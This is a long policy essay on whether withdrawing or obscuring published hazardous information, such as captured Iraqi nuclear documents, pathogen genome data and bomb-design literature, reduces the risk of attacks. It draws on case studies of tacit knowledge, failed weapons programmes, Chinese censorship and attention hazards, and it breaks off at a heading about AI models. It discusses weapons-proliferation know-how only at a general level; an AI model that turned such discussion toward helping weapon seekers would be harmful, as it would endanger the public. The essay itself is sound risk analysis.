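In March 2006 the office of the Director of National Intelligence began putting documents captured in Iraq on a public website. The documents came from some 48,000 boxes that nobody had fully examined. Two Republican legislators, Pete Hoekstra and Rick Santorum, had introduced bills to force their release, with support from a conservative magazine and the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Captured Iraqi Documents Look Strangely Familiar*. Supporters hoped outside readers would learn more about the danger Saddam Hussein had posed.

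The first warning came within weeks, in April, when the head of the UN commission that had inspected Iraq's weapons objected to a document about chemical weapons. Officials took it down about a week later (Kerr, *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*). In October, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about nuclear material on the site, and officials removed two more documents (Broad, 2006, *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*). Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency also had concerns but had not yet passed them on to Washington.

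On 2 November, the government closed the whole site to review its contents, as the *New York Times* prepared to report that experts considered some of the documents a guide to building an atomic bomb. Roughly a dozen documents had raised concern. The site had been open for seven and a half months by then, and anyone could have saved copies. The government kept copies after it returned the originals to Iraq in 2013, according to the Wilson Center's *The Latest Developments in the Odyssey of the Conflict Records Research Center*.

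The Federation of American Scientists was sceptical of the alarm. Reviewers had cleared the documents before release, and the Federation noted that people had made similar claims about other publications for decades, including the *Progressive* article. The basics of nuclear weapons had long been public, and several countries were pursuing the bomb without the Iraqi papers. That argument is stronger for the basics than for details, which the Federation agreed governments should protect.

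Politicians pushed officials to release the documents faster than anyone could read them carefully. Officials then came under pressure from a newspaper story to withdraw everything at once. Readers learned from the closure and the front-page story that the site had held something valuable, which gave anyone who had already downloaded the collection a reason to search it.

### The attacks that nobody can count

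All of these cases provide figures for the downsides of removal, such as pages withdrawn, money spent and harmless records lost, but not for the benefit, because nobody can observe an attack that removal prevented. Someone who looked for a report, failed to find it and gave up would leave no trace in the library's or agency's records.

The lack of a later attack is also weak evidence that a removal worked. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance each year that someone would use a certain document in an attack, and that removing it halved the chance. Over 20 years, the probability of no attack would rise from about 82 percent to about 90 percent. Twenty years without an attack would be likely either way, so an observer could learn almost nothing from them. Halving the chance could still have been very valuable if the attack would have killed a great many people.

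The same gap makes it hard to show that a removal was useless. Copies of the Los Alamos reports survived, so anyone who looked in the right place could still read them, but that doesn't show whether a would-be attacker looked there. We can still judge whether officials targeted the right material. When they removed records because of a name on a distribution list, or blacked out missile totals that libraries already had, they could not have prevented much, however serious the threat was.

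### Pathogen genomes

Biologists considered a similar removal and decided against it. By the early 2000s, public databases held the genetic sequences of many disease-causing microbes. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, asked a committee whether access to such data should be more restricted. In its 2004 report, *Seeking Security*, the committee advised keeping the data open.

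Its reasons resemble the obstacles the American agencies met. Databases in the United States, Europe and Japan routinely exchanged their contents, so a restriction in one country would have left the sequences available in the others. The dangerous sequences would also have been hard to identify, because harmless microbes share many genes with harmful ones. Developers of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests needed the data, sometimes urgently.

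Some biosecurity researchers now favour graded access, which would leave most biological data open and restrict a small part of it. In early 2026 a group writing in *Science* proposed a scale of "biosecurity data levels", with stricter controls for data that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A scale like this is most useful for unreleased results, because a laboratory can still decide who gets them. It may also be easier to define controls for a few new experiments than for whole genomes.

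A database could start asking users to identify themselves before they download a sequence that is already public, but this would restrict access only to its own copy. Other databases and thousands of laboratories would still have copies, and the check would mostly slow down researchers who had not saved one.

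## How much can a reader do with a dangerous document?

After Los Alamos took its technical reports offline, anyone who found the surviving copies could still read them. But carrying out a method from a document can also require materials, money and equipment, and it usually requires skill that the document doesn't supply.

### What a written method leaves out

Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. Mackenzie and Spinardi use this example to explain tacit knowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article. They say laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. Someone who has read a lot of science but never done any will fail at first if they try a delicate experiment from written instructions, and may never learn. Even an experienced scientist sometimes needs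 a colleague to demonstrate a procedure, or a long period of trial and error.

Explicit knowledge is the opposite of tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, quoting the same two sociologists, defines explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". A library can store it and a government can try to recall it. Tacit knowledge is in people, who mostly pass it on by working together, and it can die with them. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint tools. They had no instructions to follow and can't be sure they work the stone as their ancestors did.

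### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons might be uninvented, contrary to the common view that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They accepted that much of the explicit knowledge was permanently public. But if everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent them, even with the old documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that such a pause was likely, and they left open whether it would be a good thing.

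Some of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, whose staff began with the relevant physics and had to turn it into a bomb. By early 1943 the basic idea was in place, and five lectures were enough to explain it to new recruits. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, had guessed in 1942 that the theory would need "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of them were there because of a decision to purify plutonium on site, but many were working on practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

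MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By then American designers had programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world, but they still counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured force of an explosion came within 25 percent of it. Where the programs fell short, they relied on judgment, which younger designers learned from older ones. One interviewee said that a newcomer took five years to become useful, and another that real training could take ten. A third had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

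Some weapons designers had a reason to emphasise their own judgment, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that only people with testing experience were able to look after the weapons. The designers also worked on compact modern warheads with little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems and concede that judgment may matter less for simpler weapons.

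In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and it ended up with a significantly different design. These timings are weak evidence by themselves, because the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked. But Soviet designers had to develop many of the skills themselves, even with a good description and a government that gave them whatever it could.

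MacKenzie and Spinardi list three reasons not to take the argument too far. Anyone starting again would know that nuclear weapons can be built. Some of the skills would survive in civil nuclear power and the conventional arms industry. And every well-documented programme since 1945 was meant to produce a sophisticated arsenal, so the difficulties these programmes had may be a poor guide to the effort needed for one crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could make such a weapon if it obtained fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it. Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which stressed how many kinds of specialist the group would need.

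The part of the claim that remains is mainly about time. The two sociologists compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, by which they mean that it slows down someone who already has the documents, rather than someone who is still looking for them. The longer a secret programme takes, the more likely someone is to notice it. American intelligence watched South Africa's small covert programme in reasonable detail. Even so, uninvention would also require control of fissile material, and governments that no longer wanted the weapons.

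### Fogbank

The United States later had trouble remaking part of its own arsenal. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

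The agency considered a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped it, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant waiting.

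People disagreed about what the episode showed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that engineers had been unable to duplicate the component after several years of trying, while an agency spokesman denied that the agency had lost crucial skills. In response to a news report on the delay, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said the auditors had found bad management rather than missing expertise. The auditors did mostly blame management. The new plant opened about a year late, and for part of the time the agency had no money to run the pilot plant. But the auditors also recorded that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, and good management would have mattered less if the agency hadn't needed to relearn the process.

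Fogbank is a poor test of how much tacit knowledge matters, because much of the written record was also missing. The delay might have been shorter if the agency had kept full records, but nobody can say by how much. The case does show that an organisation with money, secure laboratories and working examples of its own product can forget how to make it within about twenty years.

### The Nth Country Experiment

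A secret project at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California seems to suggest the opposite. By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts called whichever country came next the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb as such a country might. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

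The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the project. The physicists had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon powerful enough to matter militarily, using only unclassified publications. They could get unclassified technical help, including time on the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The work was supposed to take a year but lasted until the end of 1966, taking about three person-years. In April 1967 the laboratory put the design through a hypothetical test.

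Dobson and Selden then briefed officials around the country before anyone told them whether the design would have worked. James Frank, the experienced Livermore designer who edited the project's report, finally told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. An internal State Department notice called the design a "workable nuclear weapons design".

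The Livermore physicists had two decades of published science to draw on and knew that such a weapon worked. They needed three person-years, a fifth of the 15 that had counted as substantial effort in the Manhattan Project. The result is strong evidence that secrecy no longer protected the design of a basic bomb from competent scientists. They could have been quicker, since they chose the harder of two approaches partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about speed.

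The word "competent" is an important qualification, however. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. He put the three who had done it in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Livermore had picked them for their ability to do independent research. He also rejected the popular belief that spies could have handed over the secret of the bomb on a few sheets of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on.

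The physicists also produced only a design on paper, which is a small part of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon. They assumed that the country would have factories, workshops and a supply of plutonium, and they estimated the cost of the plutonium in an appendix. Plants to make it would cost about $60 million to build, at 1960s prices, and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a nuclear state needs, including chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project.

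So the experiment weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument less than it first appears to. It shows that good physicists could fill the gaps in the literature on paper, but nobody had to machine a part or find out why a batch of material had failed. The design was also judged by people who had designed real weapons. A country working alone would have had nobody like Frank to tell it that the design was sound, though Dobson and Selden believed theirs was credible without a test. Their success still makes it less likely that removing publications would stop a government, because one that could afford the plants could presumably also find three good physicists.

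### Weapons programmes that worked with living things

Biology poses a different problem, because organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to handling. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past weapons programmes and concluded that the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. A programme also needed managers who let scientists share what they learned, teams that worked well together, and a stable organisation. For her later book of the same name, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected, regardless of spending, and that the greatest obstacle was lack of access to specialised knowledge.

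Part of the difficulty is that written records are, in her words, "incomplete reservoirs of knowledge" (quoted in Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). A method usually reaches another laboratory when a researcher moves there and can demonstrate it. The people who use it then adapt it to their own conditions and rarely record the changes. Someone with only the published version may therefore lack steps that were never written down.

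Even the two superpowers struggled. As Eden and colleagues summarise the book, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led Soviet scientists to concentrate on following approved procedures, and sometimes to fake results. The American programme had low priority and was repeatedly reorganised. But the inefficient Soviet programme still produced dangerous agents in very large quantities. Because the goals were so high, a finding that programmes fell short of them offers limited comfort.

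The best-known case outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes this effort as a failure, but also as the most extensive biological weapons programme that any non-state group had run. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led a team that interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the difficulties the cult ran into.

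CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, at the launch of the team's first report, that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with suitable training can follow a recipe in chemistry. If he is right, a published recipe adds more in chemistry than in biology, and mostly for readers who already have the training it assumes. One cult's failure in the 1990s can't show how another group would do, but it is evidence against the idea that a determined organisation only needs to find the right papers.

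Ouagrham-Gormley found the same organisational problems in Aum Shinrikyo and South Africa's small state programme as in large state programmes, and she argues that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. People who cannot talk freely to colleagues, or ask an outside expert why something went wrong, learn more slowly. Laws and policing that force a group to hide may therefore hold it back even if every relevant article remains available.

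### Can money replace skill?

The obvious reply is that people can increasingly buy skill. A kit's designer has already found out what goes wrong, and its user doesn't need to know why it works. A contract laboratory sells the labour of trained staff. A machine can repeat a movement that once took a technician months to learn. If enough of a task can be bought in these ways, evidence from programmes that ended decades ago will make the remaining obstacles look larger than they are.

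Lynn Eden raises this possibility in her introduction to the roundtable. Biologists had automated DNA construction and were standardising biological parts. A gene-editing method published in 2012, when the book was nearly finished, had made some genetic changes much faster and more precise. Eden asks whether claims about tacit knowledge will hold for tools like these. The book discusses the laboratory synthesis of viruses and genes, and maintains that skills and laboratory practices "remain essential elements of successful outcomes".

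MacKenzie and Spinardi faced a version of the same objection, because Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its nuclear programme abroad. Its staff still needed time to learn to use the equipment, and by its defeat in 1991 Iraq had not solved either the production of fissile material or the design of a weapon. Someone who buys one step must also connect it to the next and recognise when a result is wrong. But this argument is based on equipment from the 1980s. A tool that checks its own work, or a supplier who answers questions, removes some of that burden, and researchers have begun trials to test whether AI models can coach novices in the same way.

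A company that does laboratory work for a customer can ask what it is for, check who he is, refuse the order or call the police, whereas someone practising alone need not explain himself to anybody. So where skill is for sale, some of the opportunity for containment shifts from the library to the seller. This helps only if sellers check orders and can recognise a suspicious one.

### What removal gains when skill is scarce

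Suppose that removing a document halves a group's chance of obtaining a method, from 80 percent to 40 percent, and that the group has no other way to learn it. If the group has a 50 percent chance of making the method work, its overall chance of success falls from 40 percent to 20 percent. If it has only a 2 percent chance, its overall chance falls from 1.6 percent to 0.8 percent. The removal halves the risk in both cases, but the absolute reduction is 25 times larger in the first, while honest readers lose the same document either way.

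A very skilled group may not need the document at all, as the Livermore physicists showed for a basic design. Removal therefore helps most against people who could carry out a method but could not have worked it out themselves. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and the number probably grows as tools get easier to use. This reasoning also leaves out the skill a reader can gain from a good document, which can help by showing him what to practise and what a correct result looks like.

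Knowledge can also fade even when every document survives. From 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people trusted their calculations more as the pause went on and some of the senior staff left. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Testing stopped again in the 1990s. Gusterson (2005) describes the laboratories training new scientists to maintain devices they cannot test, and trying to make sense of data that had been in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

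Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes this erosion of skill among the ways of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside dismantling the institutions and supply networks behind the weapons. It does not require removing published documents, but it is slow and also affects defenders, since a country that lets its designers retire loses people who could judge whether someone else's weapon would work. It is an option only where the skill has few other uses. Nobody can expect skill in laboratory biology to die out through neglect, because universities teach it every year to students who will go on to work in hospitals and drug companies.

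## Does making published information harder to find reduce the danger?

An attacker has to find a document before his skill at using it matters. Libraries, publishers and search engines can make documents harder to find without destroying any copies. Whether this is worth the effort depends mostly on how hard dangerous people search.

One view is that restricting what is already public achieves nothing. In 2005 an American health official asked a scientific journal to hold back a paper on bioterrorism, calling it "a road map for terrorists". The journal published it after a short delay. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the decision, arguing that a simple Google search would turn up everything in the paper that a terrorist could use. If he was right, withholding the paper would not have hindered terrorists, but would have kept it from people who could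 have used it to improve defences.

The opposite view is that most people who might misuse information will never find it without help. Boyd (2011), who recounts the episode in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, calls Alberts's defence spurious. Thinking of a method is an important part of planning an attack, and scattered facts can become dangerous once somebody collects them. A specialist may also overestimate what an outsider would notice. Few criminals are good researchers, but one who would never have made a connection himself can still learn of it from a newspaper.

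Researchers can't easily test how making information harder to find affects people who want to build weapons. The best evidence about this kind of friction comes from a government that uses it on hundreds of millions of people.

### Friction and the Great Firewall

China's government blocks many foreign websites with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall. A user can get around it with a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes traffic through a computer abroad. In the 2010s VPNs were not very hard to get, and the government did not generally punish people for using them.

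By various estimates, only 3 to 15 percent of Chinese internet users evaded the firewall. In 2014, roughly 0.026 percent of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 1.7 percent in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked. The Twitter figures are rough estimates based on the small share of posts that carry a location, and Hong Kong differs from the mainland in other ways, but a 65-fold gap is very large for a barrier that takes a little money and a few minutes to get around.

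The political scientist Margaret Roberts describes making information harder to find as censorship by friction, in a talk summarised in APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, also says that such measures have big effects even though determined users can still reach the information.

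But the low use of VPNs has two possible explanations. People may want foreign news but find it too much trouble to get, or they may not want it much. An experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) helps to separate the two. Between 2015 and 2017, the experimenters randomly assigned university students in Beijing either to keep using the censored internet or to receive free tools to bypass the censorship for 18 months. There were 1,400 students, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Some of those with the tools also got four months of encouragement to visit blocked Western news sites. The experimenters recorded which foreign sites the students with the tools visited, and surveyed all the students repeatedly.

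Students with free access looked for politically sensitive information only when they were also temporarily encouraged to, and they kept reading it after the encouragement ended. According to the American Economic Association, those who read foreign news became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China. They passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model and found that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

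Yang drew a lesson for opponents of censorship: "We need to tell people where to look." The students had access to uncensored information for 18 months but mostly ignored it until someone directed them to it. Directing people to hazardous information creates an attention hazard, so a public warning that identifies a dangerous report could do more harm than leaving the report publicly available without comment.

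### What happened when Instagram disappeared

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. In a sample of posts tagged with mainland locations, the average number of daily Instagram users fell by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53 percent found a way around the block.

Many of them seem to have been new to evading censorship. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China overnight. In a sample of Twitter posts from the mainland, the rate of new sign-ups rose by more than 600 percent that day. Blocked pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views, although that count includes readers outside China. Roberts says that ordinary people crossed the firewall because they had lost entertainment, and that they soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned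 political material.

This differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people want to see it, as happened when Barbra Streisand tried to suppress aerial photographs of her house. Instagram became less popular after the block. People wanted to keep up a habit, and the tool they installed to do so also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pattern during the pandemic, when people looking for news of the crisis came across unrelated material that the government also wanted to hide.

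Friction seems to work best on people who hardly notice it and don't much care, but it works badly when a government suddenly takes away something that many people use every day. Closing a whole scientific database because of a few dangerous entries could therefore backfire, since it would give thousands of honest users a reason to make and share copies that include those entries. Something similar happened on a small scale when two researchers saved the Los Alamos reports.

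### Are weapon seekers like news readers?

Someone with a vague wish to do harm may be as impatient as anyone else, may not know that a useful document exists, and may settle for a cruder method he already understands. Making the document harder to find could turn many such people away without their knowing what they had missed.

The comparison is poor in other respects. A Chinese student who can't open a foreign newspaper has domestic news instead, and the foreign story will be stale in a week. A method for making a weapon may have no substitute and usually keeps its value, so it may be worth months of searching. Some groups do make the effort. A captured al-Qaeda training manual said its readers could gather at least 80 percent of the information they needed about the enemy from public sources, and in 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate cited a public GAO audit in one of its publications.

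A censor mainly wants to influence what the population as a whole believes, so a firewall succeeds even if 10 percent of people evade it. A weapons expert needs a stricter barrier, because if a single competent group could kill thousands of people, a barrier that stops everyone except that group has failed. The Chinese studies are best at measuring average effects, which don't show whether a barrier would stop such a group.

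### A thousand searchers

Suppose 1,000 people with bad intentions would find a document if it were left alone, and 20 of them could use it. A librarian or a search company then makes the document hard enough to find that 95 percent of the 1,000 give up, which leaves 50.

Suppose 1,000 people look for a hazardous document, 20 of them are capable of using it, and making it harder to find stops all but the 50 most persistent. If skill is unrelated to persistence, one capable person gets through on average, and there is about a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that none does. But if the capable people are also the most persistent, all 20 get through. The 950 people who were stopped could not have used the document anyway, so the barrier has not reduced the danger, except perhaps by delaying the capable 20.

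The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, and where it falls matters much more than whether the barrier stops 90 or 95 percent of searchers. If half of the twenty capable people get through, ten have the document.

Evidence from China suggests that skill and persistence go together, at least for getting past a firewall. Those who got past it mostly had the means and a reason to do so. Before the Instagram block, mainland Twitter users were more likely than users of Weibo, the domestic equivalent, to live in cities, write about technology and politics, and know English. Only 39 percent of the Twitter users had set their accounts to Chinese, compared with 99 percent on Weibo, although some of them were foreigners living in China.

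Weapons may be different, because skill at finding documents is not the same as skill in a laboratory. Someone obsessed with causing harm may search for years and never become good at either. Trained scientists have other work and might lose interest after a few failed searches, but they are also the most likely to have colleagues and a university library and to know the field's vocabulary, all of which make a hidden document easier to find. The Livermore physicists who designed a bomb from unclassified publications had all of these advantages.

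The case for making information harder to find is therefore strongest for people whose intention to cause harm is brief or half-formed. Someone who is angry for a week may be capable of using the information but give up before finding it, whereas a group that has spent years on a weapons programme won't stop because a report is missing from the first page of search results.

### The al-Zawahiri memo

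People who need help finding dangerous ideas may get it from their enemies. The usual evidence is a memo from a computer that al-Qaeda leaders had used in Kabul. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a looter took the computer after an American bombing raid in November 2001 and sold it to the *Wall Street Journal* for $1,100. American officials confirmed to the newspaper that the files were authentic. Cullison and Higgins (2001) first reported on the files in the *Journal* on 31 December, in *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years*, and other news organisations repeated the memo's most striking passage the same day.

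Fox News described a memo on chemical and biological weapons as "apparently written by" Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command. Bergen, in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, dates it to 15 April 1999 and identifies the recipient as Mohammed Atef, the group's military commander. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked these weapons, despite their danger, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

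He didn't say which warnings he meant. Boyd passes on a colleague's guess that they were the many news stories that followed a 1997 television appearance in which the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger of anthrax.

Leitenberg (2006) quoted the memo to argue that persistent official exaggeration was almost certainly the main reason terrorist groups had become interested in biological weapons, but one sentence from one leader can't establish so broad a claim. Harmouch (2026) instead traces al-Qaeda's work to a longstanding ambition. Years before the September 2001 attacks, its leaders regarded acquiring such weapons as an obligation, and Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty. A group with that ambition would probably have considered biological weapons eventually.

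Al-Zawahiri's sentence also can't be literally true. Earlier in the same passage he noted that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, and Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway had been news all over the world. He presumably meant that the warnings led al-Qaeda to see the weapons as something it could make for itself. Even on this narrower reading, the memo is good evidence that at least one dangerous reader took his enemies' fears as advice. It is much weaker evidence that hiding documents would help, because he picked up a general idea that officials had repeated in public.

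### When suppression attracts readers

Clumsy suppression, like a warning, can draw attention to a hazard. In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of a former intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan. Dozens of advance copies had already gone out, so readers could compare them with the censored second printing to see which passages worried the Pentagon. The censored edition went to the top of Amazon's bestseller list. Boyd also cites Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist at the time of the *Progressive* case, who thought the hydrogen bomb article would have attracted little attention if the Energy Department had just said "no comment".

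A British case from 1975 may have had more serious consequences. A newspaper reported that a formerly secret formula for a chemical weapon had become public, and officials hurried to remove the documents from libraries, although several countries had declassified the same information years before. A British professional who knew the documents remarked that an amateur could not have identified the relevant one without the newspaper's help. According to Geoffrey Forden, a weapons analyst whom Boyd cites, the story started Iraq's nerve gas programme. That is a lot to attribute to one article, since a government with chemists and money had other ways to learn that such weapons existed. Still, the newspaper had meant to close a gap in security, and its story may have helped Iraq find the information.

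The searcher example shows roughly how much publicity would cancel a barrier's benefit. If skill and persistence are unrelated, the barrier cuts the number of capable people who get the document from 20 to one. Publicity would have to multiply the number of capable searchers by more than 20 for the restriction to do more harm than good. If the capable people all get through anyway, the barrier has no benefit, and any additional searcher it attracts makes things worse. The backfire effect is therefore a stronger argument against restriction when the barrier stops few capable people.

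### Search results, reading rooms and self-restraint

A search company can stop listing a document without removing it. This mostly affects people who search by topic without a particular document in mind, who are also the most likely to give up when something is hard to find. A specialist who has the reference can still go straight to the document or follow a citation to it. Because nothing disappears, the change may go unnoticed, and the company can reverse it if it has made a mistake. But several companies would have to act, and each would need a list of what to hide, which would itself be dangerous.

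Supervised access requires a reader to give his name, and perhaps a reason, to a librarian or database manager who can refuse him. The proposals for graded access to pathogen data work this way. Supervision may deter someone who fears being identified, and a record of requests could help the police later. But custodians can also turn away people they find odd or inconvenient. Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article, would probably not have qualified for access. Once other copies are in circulation, people with something to hide are the most likely to avoid the supervised one.

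The third approach is to leave the documents alone and discourage people from pointing to them. Boyd argues that scientists, journalists and other citizens should treat this as a civic duty and enforce it through disapproval rather than law. A journalist who finds a weakness in security should ask whether anyone can fix it in time, and whether they can alert the government privately. If nobody can fix it, publicity achieves little. In 2005 ABC News sent undercover students to test security at research reactors on 25 university campuses. Six weeks before the broadcast, it told the universities and the government what it had found, which gave the universities time to correct the failures before the public learned about them.

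Restraint of this kind takes little effort and needs no list. Schneier, in *Keeping Sensitive Information Out of the Hands of Terrorists Through Self-Restraint*, points out that societies put most of their security effort into laws and technology, and much less into conscience and reputation, which Boyd relies on. But one person is enough to break the silence. If ten people independently discover the same hazard, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, there is only about a 35 percent chance that all of them will. The most optimistic person in the group in effect decides for everyone, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* adds that most people who would listen to such an appeal probably already practice self-restraint.

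Boyd concedes that a more basic question, how harmful these disclosures are, remains unsettled. Journalists and analysts had described many weak points in the years after September 2001, and terrorists had not exploited them. The few plots that came to light had needed no special insight. Boyd answers that one spectacular attack could overturn this record, so people should judge the danger in advance instead of relying on recent experience. That is reasonable for very large harms, but it also means that no period without such an attack, however long, could count against restraint.

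### What defenders lose

Measures that slow attackers also slow some of the people trying to stop them. The law professor Peter Swire's model for deciding when disclosure helps security compares how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Openness is usually better when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, as with many software flaws, and secrecy is usually better when the reverse is true, as with a military plan. If both sides would gain a lot, the information should go to selected defenders but not to the public.

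People who say that restricting public information is pointless assume that attackers gain little from it because they already have it. Publication alone doesn't show that they do. Swire also thought that secrecy protects software less well than physical defences, because attackers can probe a program repeatedly and tell one another what they learn. Hazardous documents fall between the two, because a searcher can look for a report as often as he likes with little effort, but a group can't test a weapon many times without someone noticing.

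The time defenders need also matters. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, so researchers customarily tell the company first and the public later. Developing a vaccine or installing a new ventilation system takes much longer, and some weaknesses have no remedy. Publishing such weaknesses to force a repair gives attackers a long head start.

Gregory Lewis and colleagues applied similar reasoning to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They advise researchers to consider the hazard before starting the work, to estimate how much the result would help both good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Researchers can often achieve most of this by choosing whom to tell. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher about an idea, or publishing it in an obscure subfield's journal, can sometimes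 bring nearly all the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

The same three writers also criticize secrecy within biosecurity. They complain that people shut down conversations by calling something an information hazard, even when it is already public, and then can't explain the danger because the explanation might be hazardous too. People also tell newcomers to leave the subject to experts, but there may be no group of experts working on it. If careful people stop talking, the discussion may move to places where nobody takes precautions.

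Secrecy can also allow dangerous research to continue. In the early 1970s, a graduate student told other students about a virus experiment her laboratory was planning. Robert Pollack, a scientist outside the laboratory, then warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about a danger the group had not fully thought through. Crawford and colleagues cite this as an example of an informal check that works only if people talk about their work. If a laboratory keeps its plans secret, outsiders can't warn it of dangers, and regulators and ethics boards can't object.

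Making information harder to find also hurts public debate. Buying a $500 respirator for each of 80 million people, about 1 percent of the world's population, would cost $40 billion, not counting storage. A government that asked for the money without describing the threat would be asking taxpayers to trust a few specialists whose work outsiders couldn't check for mistakes. Officials could describe the general danger without giving a method, but sometimes the general idea is the most dangerous part.

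Withholding details for a time is often the easier compromise. After a religious cult poisoned 751 people in Oregon in 1984, officials asked the *Journal of the American Medical Association* not to describe the method, fearing imitators. According to Boyd, its editors agreed and withheld the description for twelve years. Nobody knows whether this prevented another poisoning, and it may have left some doctors less prepared to recognise one. The crime itself was public knowledge, however. Crawford and colleagues note that investigators uncovered it only after one of the cult's leaders publicly accused another member and asked for an inquiry into the group's laboratory.

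## What changes when AI models have been trained on the published record?

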